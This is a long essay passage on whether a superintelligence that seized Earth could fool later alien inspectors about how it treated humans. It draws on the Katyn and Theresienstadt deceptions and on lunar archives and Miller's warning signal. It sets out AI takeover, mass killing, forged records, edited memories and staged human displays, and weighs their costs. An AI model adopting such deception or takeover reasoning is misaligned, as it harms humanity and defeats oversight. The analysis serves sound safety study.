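Some people doubt that humans could keep a superintelligence unsure whether it is in a simulation. They have argued that the AI could recognize the real world by how so many people respond to its actions, which a simulation's operators couldn't fake. Suppose the AI makes some trades on the stock market, and within a day human traders make a billion more in response. The operators could easily generate a billion stupid trades. They would find it much harder to generate the trades that a world full of humans would have made in response to moves cleverer than anything the operators could think of.

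This is a good argument when the forger is less intelligent than whoever it wants to fool. The judged agent is in the opposite position, and it understands its own moves and can model or simulate the humans who would have responded to them. The AI in the market example can also make a strange trade and watch what happens. But an observer that arrives a million years later has only a finished archive, and the agent may have spent a century perfecting each day of trading in it.

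The argument still partly holds if the agent takes shortcuts. If it uses rules of thumb to invent the reactions of eight billion people, an observer with more computing power may notice regularities that real crowds don't have. The agent can avoid this by simulating all eight billion in full, but doing so would actually create those people.

### Counting the checks

If an observer makes n independent checks, and a forgery passes each with probability q, the chance that it passes all of them is qⁿ.

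| Chance of passing each check | 10 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The formula holds only if the checks are independent. An agent that made every trace itself can run the visitor's tests in advance and replace whatever fails, so it will pass nearly every check it has foreseen. Suppose it passes 995 of a thousand checks because it foresaw them, and has a 99% chance of passing each of the other five. It then goes undetected with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%, instead of the 0.004% that the formula gives.

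Evidence the agent doesn't control is a much better check, because the agent cannot alter it and may not know what it contains. If a forged history has only a 1% chance of agreeing with a photograph the agent has never seen, comparing the two is as severe a test as about 460 independent checks, each of which the forgery has a 99% chance of passing.

### Katyn

In the spring of 1940 the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them army officers. Stalin had signed the order, which condemned 21,857 people, on March 5, according to Fischer in *Stalin's Killing Field*. The NKVD buried several thousand of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. Germany occupied the area in 1941, found the graves in early 1943 and announced the discovery that April. Two days later Moscow radio blamed the Germans. The Soviets claimed that the prisoners had still been alive when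 the Germans arrived, so the forgers had to make the graves look more than a year newer than they were.

The Red Army retook Smolensk in September 1943. *The Katyn Lie* (Wasilewski, 2020) describes how security officers then spent more than three months preparing the site. They opened the pits, put forged documents dated after the killings beside the bodies, and threatened witnesses, often with charges of collaborating with the Germans, until they changed their accounts. The state appointed a commission under the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko only after these preparations, and the commission's official title already named the Germans as the killers. At its opening meeting, the novelist and commission member Aleksey Tolstoy said that the graves should definitely contain some papers dated later than 1940. Sergei Kruglov, who had helped to run the preparations, replied that anything dated later than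 spring 1940 would be material evidence.

The report of the Soviet Special Commission (1944) lists nine documents that the commission found on six bodies. The latest is an unsent postcard dated June 20, 1941, two days before Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Two others are receipts for gold watches that prisoners handed over in December 1939. Notes on the back record that the watches were sold in March 1941. If the receipts themselves were genuine, the forgers needed to add only a line to each.

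The false date caused trouble almost at once. In January 1944 the commission showed its findings to foreign journalists, and Richard Lauterbach of *Time* asked why men supposedly shot in August and September were wearing sweaters and thermal underwear. One member of the commission replied that the nights turned cold in September, and Tolstoy said the prisoners had no other clothes. Later Soviet documents moved the killings to "autumn", and Wasilewski thinks Lauterbach's question may have been the reason. But the published report still includes a woman's testimony that trucks arrived at the end of August and that shots followed. The postcard was a mistake too, because the man who supposedly wrote it had not died at Katyn.

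Most of the visitors accepted the story anyway. Fischer writes that three American journalists and Kathleen Harriman, the US ambassador's daughter, endorsed the commission's findings after seeing the planted exhibits. Harriman later withdrew her statement before a congressional committee.

The story did worse where the Soviet government did not control the evidence. At the Nuremberg trials, Soviet prosecutors blamed a German construction battalion under a "Lieutenant Colonel Arnes". The real officer, Friedrich Ahrens, testified for the defense that he had commanded a signals regiment and arrived only in November 1941. The tribunal convicted nobody of the killings.

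German aircraft had also photographed the forest during the war, and the film ended up in American archives. In 1981 Robert Poirier, a CIA analyst, published a study of pictures from 17 flights between 1941 and 1944. Fischer reports that the pictures showed that the ground at the graves was disturbed before the Germans arrived and did not change during the occupation, and that the NKVD bulldozed graves and removed bodies afterward. The forgers could not have made their story fit photographs they had never seen.

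The Soviet state kept trying to destroy the evidence it still held. According to *A statement in connection with Russian attempts to distort the truth*, from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev authorized the destruction of the victims' personal files in 1959, and the KGB, the NKVD's successor, poured lye into graves near Kharkiv in 1969. But the execution order survived in Moscow.

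On April 13, 1990, the Soviet news agency TASS finally admitted Soviet responsibility. UPI (1990) reported the same day that the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had given his Polish counterpart documents showing that the Soviets had killed the officers. TASS blamed Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's secret-police chief, "and his henchmen". The documents did not include the order Stalin had signed, which the Russian government released only in 1992.

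Katyn supports the idea that evidence held by others can expose a forgery even when the forger controls the scene of the crime. It gives less reason to expect a confession. The Soviet admission came after a political upheaval in Moscow, decades after investigators abroad had concluded that the Soviets were guilty. A superintelligence might never have a successor that wanted to open its files. Katyn is also a forgery that failed, and historians cannot list the ones that were never detected.

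As with Aktion 1005, the forgers could not reach much of the evidence because rivals of roughly equal strength held it. An agent that has taken over Earth may have no such rivals. The nearest equivalent to the aerial film would be light that left Earth before the agent could alter it.

### An observer of unknown ability

Whether a forgery succeeds also depends on who examines it. The agent can test its fakes with the best instruments it has, but an alien that has studied a thousand dead planets may know signs of fabrication that the agent has never thought of. A less capable visitor might accept the archive as readily as Harriman accepted the exhibits at Katyn. The agent doesn't know which it will meet. If contact is hundreds of millions of years away, as Hanson's team expects, the aliens may well have had longer to develop than the agent.

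While it waits, the agent can keep improving any part of the forgery it still holds. But once visitors take away a sample or make a recording, it can no longer change that part. A weak observer might take home a tooth it can't interpret and later trade the tooth to a stronger observer. Poirier similarly worked with pictures taken about 40 years earlier by airmen who did not know what they would show.

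In the earlier example, an agent that could gain only a millionth of its future and lose all of it needed a forgery that aliens would detect less than once in ten thousand times. If it thinks there is even a 1% chance that its observer can expose the forgery, the risk is a hundred times too high. The same risk would hardly matter to a young, insecure agent that could gain 1% of its future.

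## Keeping living or simulated humans as a display

The judged agent could also let visitors meet some humans. They look like better evidence than archived records such as a census, because visitors can question them. Their value as evidence depends on what sort of people they are and where they came from.

### Kinds of exhibit

| Exhibit | What its existence proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
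| A free population | Humans can live and organize themselves under the agent | How many died in the takeover, and whether these people descend from the survivors |
| A small managed group | The agent can keep humans alive and has chosen to | What happened to everyone else |
| People rebuilt from stored brain scans | The agent recorded human minds in detail | Whether it killed the originals, and whether it edited the scans |
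| Uploads in a simulation | The agent can run programs that behave like humans | Whether the programs are conscious, and whether they copy anyone who ever lived |
| Puppets with no inner life | The agent knows how humans behave | Whether any humans survive |

Even a planet of eight billion free people might have grown from a few thousand survivors. If a population doubles every 30 years, 5,000 people become eight billion in a little over 600 years. A visitor could look for the loss of genetic variety that usually follows a near-extinction, but an agent with genome archives could restore that variety.

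*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a hostile reply to the 2023 letter by Miller and his colleagues, argues that an AI would need to keep only a few thousand humans to get every benefit the letter promises, just as conserving three-toed sloths does not require a billion of them. The AI could house the humans in a space habitat and shut off life support or release sedatives if they caused trouble. A visitor might find these people healthy without learning from them what happened to the other eight billion.

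Even if the people on display descend from those alive at the takeover, they may not be a continuation of them. Dogs descend from wolves, and an agent with a million years to breed humans could change them at least as much. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he doesn't count an optimized "facsimile" of humanity as survival. He compares such an AI to people who decide to preserve nature, then remove the suffering of wild animals and adjust the rest to their taste.

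People rebuilt from scans raise the opposite difficulty, because they may remember their childhoods before the takeover perfectly even though the agent destroyed their bodies centuries ago. Some philosophers hold that a person survives wherever memory and character continue, while others hold that the original died and someone else now has the memories. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. An observer who adopts his rule has to ask the copies whether the originals agreed, but the agent may have edited the copies to say yes.

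### Smiling for the cameras

One advocate of the reputation argument passes on a friend's objection: "What if we were just nerve-stapled to smile for the cameras?" (In the video game *Alpha Centauri*, nerve stapling makes rebellious workers docile.) Under Greenblatt's definition of death, people whose brains an AI had rewired to approve of it would also count as dead. The advocate replies that an honest agent would welcome inspectors and build durable records, but this answers the objection only to the extent that the inspection is reliable.

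An inspector could arrive unannounced and choose whom to see at random. If one person in a hundred is living badly, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Random sampling would expose an agent that had prepared a few pleasant villages, but not one that had given everybody pleasant false memories, because everyone in the sample would believe they were living well. Arriving unannounced would also be difficult in space, because the agent would probably see a ship slowing down long before it landed.

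Private interviews work because people who are afraid may talk once the guards have gone. On a planet full of the agent's sensors, the inspector would have to hold the interviews aboard its own ship. Even there, privacy would not help if the agent had edited a person's memories, because she would sincerely report a happy childhood that she never had.

The inspector could examine her brain instead. It might find a drug, an implant or a damaged region, but to recognize an edited memory, it would need to know what an unedited one looks like, and the agent controls all the brains available for comparison. A careless editor would leave contradictions between one person's memories and another's, or between a memory and a scar. After enough time, the agent wouldn't need to edit memories, because it could teach children a false history. Visitors who come a million years after the takeover will meet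 nobody who remembers it, unless the agent has kept people alive ever since.

An inspector who stays for 50 years is harder to fool, because the agent has to keep up the performance the whole time for everyone the inspector might meet. By then the agent is giving these people real food, houses and freedom of movement. The agent could still edit their feelings, or the inspector's memories. Some volunteers might therefore leave with the inspector, to see whether they stay content away from the agent and whether their children turn out differently. An agent that had altered human genes could pass even that test. Staying longer would also not show the inspector what happened before it arrived.

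### The Red Cross at Theresienstadt

The SS, though much weaker than a superintelligence, deceived inspectors at Theresienstadt without editing anyone's memory. Theresienstadt was a ghetto and concentration camp in German-occupied Bohemia from which the SS sent Jews to extermination camps and other killing sites. About 155,000 people passed through it before the end of the war. Some 35,000 died there of hunger and disease, and 83,000 died after deportation.

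The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) spent 22 months negotiating for a visit, which the Germans postponed five times, according to *What did he really see?* (Palmieri, 2026). Denmark was also pressing for news of about 450 Danish Jews whom the Germans had deported there. The SS used the delay to have prisoners clean and repair the streets, plant rose bushes and renovate ground-floor rooms along the route. *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (holocaust.cz) also describes signs to a bank and a café, and a school where no lesson ever took place. On the day of the visit, war veterans and disabled people had to stay indoors.

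The ghetto was also far too crowded to show to anyone. Between May 16 and 18, 1944, the SS deported 7,503 people to Auschwitz, according to *Theresienstadt*, by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM). The SS chose mainly the sick, the elderly and the disabled, and only 385 of the 7,503 survived the war.

On June 23 the Swiss delegate Maurice Rossel and two Danish officials toured the ghetto with SS officers for about eight hours. Paul Eppstein, the head of the Jewish council, played the mayor, with a bruise under his eye from a beating by the camp's commandant. He gave the visitors false statistics and a speech the SS had written. They saw a soccer game, a trial for theft and a children's opera. Palmieri writes that Rossel could not talk to any inhabitant except Eppstein. The delegation could speak to Danish prisoners, but the historian Tarabini Fracapane has found that at a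 roll call the day before, the Danes were given instructions and threatened with deportation if they revealed the real conditions.

Rossel reported that the Theresienstadt ghetto was a normal Jewish town with food that people could not find even in Prague. He also called it a "final camp" from which inmates were not normally sent elsewhere. That summer the SS began making a propaganda film there, and after filming they deported most of the cast to Auschwitz. In total, the SS deported more than 18,000 people from Theresienstadt to Auschwitz that autumn.

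The visit may have led the SS to kill other prisoners sooner. At Auschwitz-Birkenau the SS had kept thousands of earlier deportees from Theresienstadt together in a "family camp", possibly to show to the Red Cross as well. The historians Miroslav Kárný and Otto Dov Kulka argue that after Rossel's report the ICRC no longer pressed to see Birkenau, so the SS had no further use for the family camp. In July the SS murdered about 6,500 of the people there. If Kárný and Kulka are right, people kept for display can lose their usefulness to their keeper as soon as an inspector is satisfied.

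Palmieri believes that Rossel saw through the display. The report repeatedly expresses astonishment, and Rossel took five of his 38 photographs of a fire drill that had nothing to do with his mission, perhaps as a hint. But in a 1979 interview he refused to retract what he had written. Whatever he privately thought, irony was a poor way to warn anyone, because the report stated the false claim about deportations plainly. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt*, the ICRC declined to publicize his impressions in September 1944, partly because it feared Germany would use them as propaganda.

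Today the ICRC won't visit detainees unless the authorities accept five conditions:

- access to all detainees
- access to all the premises they use
- private interviews with detainees whom its own delegates select
- repeat visits
- a full list of detainees, or permission to compile one

Rossel's visit met none of these conditions. The ICRC could not have forced Germany to accept them, because the 1929 Geneva Convention did not protect civilians, but it could have refused to issue a favorable report without them.

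Other failures were easier to avoid. Rossel had been in the field for less than three months, and he certified that people were not deported, which a one-day visit could not establish. Nine days before the visit, a Czechoslovak diplomat had given the ICRC a report by escapees from Auschwitz that described the murder of people from Theresienstadt. An ICRC official later asked Rossel about 30,000 people missing from the population figures, and Rossel could not explain where they had gone.

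Counting people and comparing the total with outside records would work against a superintelligence too, if such records existed. Private interviews might have been useful in 1944, because the Danes knew the truth but were afraid to tell it, and Eppstein still tried to warn Rossel that the prisoners had no way out. Interviews would be less useful against an agent that edits memories, because no one would know there was anything to warn about.

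### What real care would cost

Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month. Preserving Earth would use less than a billionth of the resources the AI will eventually reach, and keeping people only as uploads would use perhaps a trillionth. Considering mass alone, Turchin calculates that housing all of humanity in space stations, at ten tons per person, would take less than one part in a hundred billion of the solid matter easily available in the solar system.

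In the deterrence condition, G is now whatever the agent saves by staging a display instead of looking after people properly. If it would otherwise have preserved Earth, this saving is at most a billionth of its future. If there is a 1% chance, as assumed earlier, that aliens exist and care enough to affect the agent's fate, and a 1% chance that they would see through the display, the agent runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of punishment. If the punishment is total ruin, the expected loss is at least 100,000 times the saving, even if the display uses no resources.

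The result depends on how severe the penalty is. The table gives the chance of exposure above which a superintelligence expects to lose less by really caring for humans than by keeping a display, still assuming that the display uses no resources and that there is a 1% chance that aliens matter.

| Share of its future the agent loses if exposed | Real care is cheaper if exposure is likelier than |
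|---|---|
| Everything | 1 in 10 million |
| One thousandth | 1 in 10,000 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 1 in 100 |
| One ten-millionth | Never cheaper |

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, which an AI with only a slight preference for humans would rather keep. This is a serious objection to relying on the AI's kindness, but it matters much less for deterrence, because the AI would also lose galaxies if it were punished. If preserving Earth means giving up one galaxy in a billion, a 1% chance of being exposed and losing everything is an expected loss of 10 million galaxies.

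These numbers also make nerve stapling look like a poor way to save resources. A docile person eats as much as a free one, so an agent that kept billions of real humans and edited them all would save almost no food or space, and its motive would more likely be control.

### Reasons to prefer fewer humans

Soares argues that a species that has built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking humans apart is easier than monitoring them forever. Paul Christiano replied with an estimate that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion. Another commenter thought that several superintelligent guards per person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. If so, fear of humans is a poor reason for an established agent to kill them. But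 people under permanent guard are hardly free, and an inspector would have to decide whether the guards were there to stop them from building a rival AI or from complaining.

Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover itself, setting aside extinction from later industrial growth, would kill about a quarter of all people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. A weak AI might be unable to secure its victory without killing people. He also notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, but commenters reply that a coup leader usually wants people to rule over, while an AI may not.

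If mass killing raised the agent's chance of winning by one percentage point, the gain would be worth ten million times the resources needed to preserve Earth and, as with the insecure young AI earlier, would match the whole expected penalty from aliens. The agent could then kill billions, win, and treat the survivors generously with almost none of its resources. Visitors would find a real and contented population, but they shouldn't infer anything from it about the takeover, because keeping the survivors contented would take so little.

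Observers may also be indifferent to humans. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* suggests that most advanced aliens will be AIs that escaped their creators' control, and that an AI could ally with them. Indifference alone would have to be nearly universal to remove the incentive to preserve Earth. If only one in a thousand of the observers assumed above cared about humans, the expected loss from a 1% chance of exposure and total ruin would still be 100 times what the agent saved. Observers who preferred a ruthless ally would weaken that incentive more, because the rewards they offered could cancel the penalties.

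### Brain scans for sale

An agent can also preserve something that aliens value without treating anyone well. Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly save human brain states and sell them to aliens, who might run them in a zoo. He asks what would happen to us if aliens bought several copies of the same person, started them only billions of years later, or distorted their minds before restoring them. He expects most versions of this trade to involve a step that most people would call death. Turchin, however, recommends that an AI determined to kill humanity scan people first, because the scans would make the killing reversible. He estimates that a few milligrams of matter could store all the information about humans.

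Scans of humans may be more attractive goods than living people. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that an AI could sell scans to the widest variety of buyers and could rebuild a human society from them for any customer who wanted one. Some buyers might prefer humans as they were on the day of the takeover to descendants who had changed over millions of years. Such buyers would reward the AI for making good scans, whether or not it killed the people afterward.

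The trade could expose an agent with something to hide. An unedited scan contains a person's memories up to the moment of scanning, so the buyer can run it and ask the person what happened. If the agent had killed everyone instantly and without warning, the scans would contain no memory of it, so Turchin's advice to kill painlessly and instantly, meant as mercy, would also help the agent hide the killing. If people had spent weeks hiding from machines, the agent would have to edit billions of scans consistently or sell only those of people who had noticed nothing.

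### Whether a simulated exhibit contains people

An agent might simulate happy humans to avoid spending resources on real ones. Suppose the simulation is so detailed that an inspector can interview anybody in it, watch them for years and follow every step of the computation that serves as their brain, and still find nothing missing. Functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on what its parts do and not on what they are made of, would say that these people are conscious. On that view, the agent has created happy people while trying to fake them. It would kill them if it switched them off when the inspector left, and the inspector would kill them by destroying the agent's computers as punishment.

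This conclusion depends on functionalism. Others think that consciousness needs living tissue, or some physical process that ordinary computers lack. If they are right, nobody in the simulation is happy or unhappy, however exact it is, and the moral problem disappears. But the inspector couldn't discover that the simulated people weren't conscious by talking to them, because they would say everything that real people would. It would have to find out that they were running on a computer, which is easy if the agent admits it and harder if hidden computers are controlling robot bodies.

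A careful observer might not notice that a display has no people in it. An observer could always catch this only if whatever produces human behavior in full also produces consciousness, so that a puppet without consciousness would eventually get the behavior wrong. An actor's performance gives some reason to doubt that. One superintelligence might improvise the words of a million villagers without running a separate mind for each, much as a novelist writes dialogue for people who don't exist. Bennett's logical depth doesn't rule this out, just as it doesn't rule out a shortcut to forged letters.

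An inspector with access to the computation would have a better chance of detecting puppets. It could ask a villager what she was thinking while alone on a road the day before, then look for that thought in the program's state from that time. A puppet computed only when somebody talks to it would have no such state. The agent could pass this test by computing the villagers' private thoughts all day, but the more of their thinking it computed, the harder it would be for a functionalist to deny that they were people.

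By inspecting a display thoroughly, an observer may therefore cause the agent to create the people the observer is checking for. An observer who believes that simulated people can be conscious has a reason to avoid demanding ever more detail, and to ask what will happen to the inhabitants afterward. It could ask the agent for a copy of the simulation and the means to run it. The copy's inhabitants would then no longer depend on the agent wanting to impress visitors, and the observer could question them without the agent listening.

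## Records of humanity made before advanced AI

Records that humans made before the agent existed could give an inspector something to compare with the contented humans it meets on the agent's world, where everything else it sees may also come from the agent. For example, the agent might present a habitat of 5,000 cheerful people and claim that there were never many more, and that humans never much cared who governed them. A census from 2026 would show that there were once eight billion people, and almost any newspaper from that time would show that people cared a great deal about who governed them.

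Records of humanity made before advanced AI are most useful for judging whether people live well by their own standards, because an observer has to learn those standards from a source other than the superintelligence. Genomes from before the takeover would let an inspector check whether the superintelligence had bred humans to be docile. A well-preserved brain might show what unedited memories look like.

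Records made before advanced AI don't cover how a superintelligence later treated its creators. Humans would have written the same novels and the same warnings about AI whether the agent was going to treat them well or mistreat them, so the records alone have a likelihood ratio of 1 between kindness and hidden mistreatment. They become useful when an observer compares them with the agent's own account. Suppose the agent claims that everyone volunteered for uploading within a month of the takeover. If surveys from the month before found that most people would refuse, the claim is hard to believe. But an agent that has read the surveys can tell a slower and more plausible story. The records therefore work best against an agent that lies about what humans were like, or one that doesn't know which records the observer has.

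Early writing about what people feared from AI is weaker evidence of how a superintelligence treated humans, because it was written before the superintelligence existed. Later observers can still use it to learn which tricks to look for, such as forcing captives to smile for the cameras.

### Ordinary copies on Earth

Researchers who study human writing already want text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because machine-written text has been spreading across the web ever since. The programmer John Graham-Cumming compares this older text to low-background steel, which was made before nuclear explosions began putting radioactive particles into the air in 1945. Steelmakers used that air in their furnaces, so builders of sensitive radiation detectors sought steel from ships that had sunk earlier. In 2023 Graham-Cumming started a website that lists uncontaminated text, including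 a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. Robyn Speer, who maintained a database of how often people use particular words, stopped updating it in 2024, saying that nobody had reliable information about how humans had used language since 2021.

Older text also disappears. In February 2025 The New York Times counted more than 8,000 pages that US government websites had taken down within a few days. Many remained readable because the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, had saved copies. The archive is vulnerable too. In October 2024 hackers stole data on 31 million of its users, and attacks kept its site offline for days. In August 2025 the discussion site Reddit began blocking it from saving most Reddit pages because AI companies had been collecting Reddit's text from the archive, so the demand for human writing to train AI is making recent human writing harder to preserve.

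In all these cases, whoever changes or deletes the text controls only some of the copies. A government can edit its own website but not the disks in San Francisco, and a hacker who wiped those disks would still miss printed books and private downloads. An agent that has taken over Earth controls every copy and can alter them all in the same way, so comparing them would reveal nothing. The collections would be more useful before a takeover, if an AI were gradually rewriting history while humans still ran their own libraries.

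### Archives built to last

Some people have built archives that should outlive anyone able to look after them. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) describes several. The Arctic World Archive, which opened in 2017, keeps reels of film in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, deposited 21 terabytes there in 2020. Memory of Mankind buries millimeter-thick ceramic plates, which can each hold five million characters, in an Austrian salt mine. Its organizers give out tokens with a map so that people in the distant future can find the mine.

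Microsoft's Project Silica writes data inside glass with very short laser pulses. *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* reported in February 2026 that the method now works in borosilicate glass, which is used in oven doors, and that aging tests suggest a life of at least 10,000 years. According to the slides in Microsoft's *Project Silica* (2026), a plate of borosilicate holds 2 terabytes, while a plate of the purer, more expensive glass holds 4.8. Microsoft has finished the research, and according to the slides, the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product. The glass is therefore promising for an archive, but nobody has yet filled a vault with it.

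Several archives have been sent to the Moon, but not all landed safely. According to the Arch Mission Foundation's *The Lunar Library*, the first version crash-landed in 2019, the second missed the Moon and may now lie in the South Pacific, and the third landed safely in February 2024. The foundation believes the crashed one is intact. The third contains the English Wikipedia and material on thousands of languages, etched in nickel, and *A Lunar Library* places it in a crater 300 kilometers from the Moon's south pole. The foundation's *The Pyramid Library (Firefly, 2025)* describes a hand-sized golden pyramid, delivered by another lander in March 2025, with the English Wikipedia encoded in DNA.

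More archives are planned for the Moon. Astrobotic (2025) booked a further etched archive on a lander called Griffin-1. NASA (2026) announced in October that the lander had passed tests at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and in mid-November Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) gave its launch date as late 2026. A French-led project, Sanctuary on the Moon, plans to send 24 sapphire discs in 2027, according to CNRS News' *Reaching for the Moon for the sake of humanity*.

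Both Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, carry a copy of the Golden Record, the archive farthest from Earth. NASA's *What are the contents of the Golden Record?* lists 115 images, greetings in 55 languages and 90 minutes of music. A printed message from President Carter also gives a rough population count of more than four billion. But the committee that selected the pictures chose to leave out war and poverty, and hardly anybody in 1977 would have thought to mention a fear of AI. An alien with no other source would get an outdated and rather flattering baseline for humanity.

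*Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Voyager 1 has been sending a signal without data since November 14, 2026, and that NASA had not fixed the fault by its November 27 update. The fault doesn't affect the spacecraft's copy of the Golden Record, which needs no power. According to a study quoted in *Voyager Will Reach A Hypothetical Region In 300 Years* (Felton, 2025), interstellar matter will almost certainly have made the outward-facing side of that copy unreadable after five billion years, but the side facing the spacecraft will probably survive.

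| Archive | Medium | Location | Expected life | Who gives the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic World Archive | Film | Spitsbergen, Norway | 500–1,000 years | Turchin and Denkenberger |
| Project Silica | Glass | No permanent archive yet | At least 10,000 years | Microsoft |
| Memory of Mankind | Ceramic plates | Salt mine, Austria | 1 million years | Turchin and Denkenberger |
| Griffin-1 archive | Microscopic etchings | Awaiting launch to the Moon | Millions of years | Astrobotic |
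| Golden Record | Gold-plated copper | Voyager 1 and 2 | About 5 billion years for the inner side | Felton |

Most of these estimates come from people who made the archive or want others to make one, and they all assume that nobody tries to destroy it.

### An archive for the next civilization

Turchin and Denkenberger propose a much more ambitious archive on the Moon. It is meant for a catastrophe that kills every human but leaves other life on Earth, so that another intelligent species might evolve, perhaps 100 million years later. If that species found human DNA and enough human culture, it could bring people back. In return, it would learn how its predecessors had died and might avoid dying the same way. They call this a trade, but admit that the finders could take the information without reviving anyone.

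The archive would go on the Moon because little on Earth's surface lasts 100 million years. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that a one-kilogram meteorite hits a given ten-meter square about once in 25 million years, and they think several meters of lunar soil would protect digital data for hundreds of millions of years. Biological samples would also have to stay below 77 kelvin, which limits them to permanently shadowed craters near the poles.

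By one estimate, the smallest useful archive would be about 100 gigabytes. The text of the English Wikipedia takes up about 10 gigabytes and a human genome about 0.7. Additional genomes need much less space because people differ so little genetically. Discs that hold 100 gigabytes weigh very little and could travel on landers already planned for other purposes, for about a million dollars. A lander built to carry the archive could cost a billion.

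The finders also have to know where to dig, so the plan includes a beacon, a pattern of craters around the site that nobody could mistake for a natural one. Only a civilization with spacecraft could see craters ten meters wide. To be visible through a one-meter telescope on Earth, they would have to be about 500 meters wide, and making each one would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile weighing many thousands of tons.

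One part of the plan could produce evidence about a takeover. Humans may have only days of warning about what will kill them, so Turchin and Denkenberger suggest a machine on the Moon that stores about 100 kilobytes of news from Earth every day. When the transmissions stop, it drops the finished disc down a hole and buries it. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) also stresses the value of preserving the chronology of a disaster. Unlike the other archives here, which end before the agent does anything, this one could include the agent's first days. But the machine stores whatever the transmitter sends, so an agent that seized the transmitter could keep sending ordinary news until it was ready to collect the disc.

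The plan is not meant for this case. Turchin and Denkenberger reason that if a new civilization evolves on Earth, humans probably died before building advanced AI.

### What the agent could reach

An agent in control of the solar system could reach all these archives. It would already hold the mines on Earth. Even human spacecraft can reach the Moon in a few days, and the landing sites are public. A beacon that helped others find an archive would also guide the agent to it.

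The Voyagers are farther away, but a faster probe could catch them. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) gives Voyager 1's speed as 61,155 kilometers an hour. The spacecraft reached one light-day from Earth on November 18, 2026, after 49 years. If the agent waited another century and then sent a probe at 1% of the speed of light, the probe would catch Voyager 1 in roughly ten months, about three light-days from Earth. If the agent waited a million years, Voyager 1 would be 57 light-years away, and a probe at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 570 years. Voyager 1 will have been silent for most of that time, but the agent could search for it using NASA's tracking data. The agent might also leave the spacecraft alone, since little on the Golden Record could embarrass it.

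Humans could also try to hide archives instead of marking them, by scattering small metal discs through the solar system without recording where they went. The discs would last long enough. *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017) cites an erosion rate for iron meteorites of 22 micrometers per million years. At that rate, a millimeter of metal would last 45 million years.

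Scattering helps because the agent must find every disc, while an observer needs only one. If humans scatter 1,000 discs and the agent has a 99% chance of finding each, it will miss ten on average. But a disc that is hidden well enough to escape the agent is usually hard for anyone else to find. If an observer has only a 1% chance of finding each of those ten, its chance of finding any is about 10%, even if the agent lets it search. The observer would also have to make sure that the agent had not planted the disc it found.

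A signal sent at the speed of light is the only kind of record in this group that the agent cannot overtake.

### A warning to aliens

James D. Miller, who co-wrote the 2023 letter to a future superintelligence, proposes such a signal in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*. Humans would use existing dishes, such as those NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft, to send a short, repeating message. It would warn that Earth may soon produce a misaligned superintelligence and that nobody should run or build anything on instructions from Earth. It would also include a rule that aliens should treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well, and a promise that humans will do the same for any AI the aliens build.

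Miller has several reasons for thinking this would protect people:

- Aliens who ignore instructions from Earth are harder to take over by radio. The AI would have to send ships, which are slower, so a takeover of Earth gains it less and it may be less willing to risk one.
- The rule gives a misaligned AI a selfish reason to keep humans alive and comfortable.
- The text of the message will end up in the AI's training data, where it might make the AI take the possibility of aliens more seriously.
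- An AI that wants to know whether anybody heard has to wait for a reply. Miller suggests aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, partly because the wait would be so long.

The rule depends on premises 3 and 4 of the reputation argument. To apply it, aliens have to learn how the AI treated its creators and detect a false account. Miller wants them to trust nothing from Earth until they have "somehow verified" that no malicious AI is in charge, but doesn't explain how they could do so. The human half of the promise also matters only if humans remain powerful enough to keep it.

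Commenters on the essay doubted that aliens could understand the message. Miller mentions CosmicOS, an artificial language meant to be intelligible to any civilization with physics and computers. One commenter asked whether anybody had tested it on physicists who had never seen it, and nobody could name such a test. A second replied that hackers have broken much harder codes, but a codebreaker usually knows that the code contains an ordinary message. The first commenter pointed out that an English speaker who had never seen Chinese writing might find encrypted English easier to work out than plain Chinese. The second then suggested starting with pictures, coded like an old television signal. Pictures might convey a planet or a machine fairly well, but it is hard to see how they would convey a conditional promise about how to treat somebody else's AI.

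Other commenters feared that a hostile civilization would hear the message and wipe humanity out. Miller answers that any civilization able to do this already knows Earth has life, because the atmosphere has shown it for hundreds of millions of years, and that humans will have built their own superintelligence before an attack could arrive. But the ancient atmosphere revealed only life, and a civilization that doesn't care about microbes or dinosaurs might care about a message saying that humans are about to build a dangerous rival.

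Miller concedes that the warning could backfire if humans build an AI that shares their values, since aliens who had received it would distrust that AI too. This harm is probably smaller than it looks, because any careful observer should distrust an unknown superintelligence's account of itself even without a warning. The project may do more serious harm on Earth. Miller admits that most people would find it strange, and that this could hurt the credibility of those who work on AI safety.

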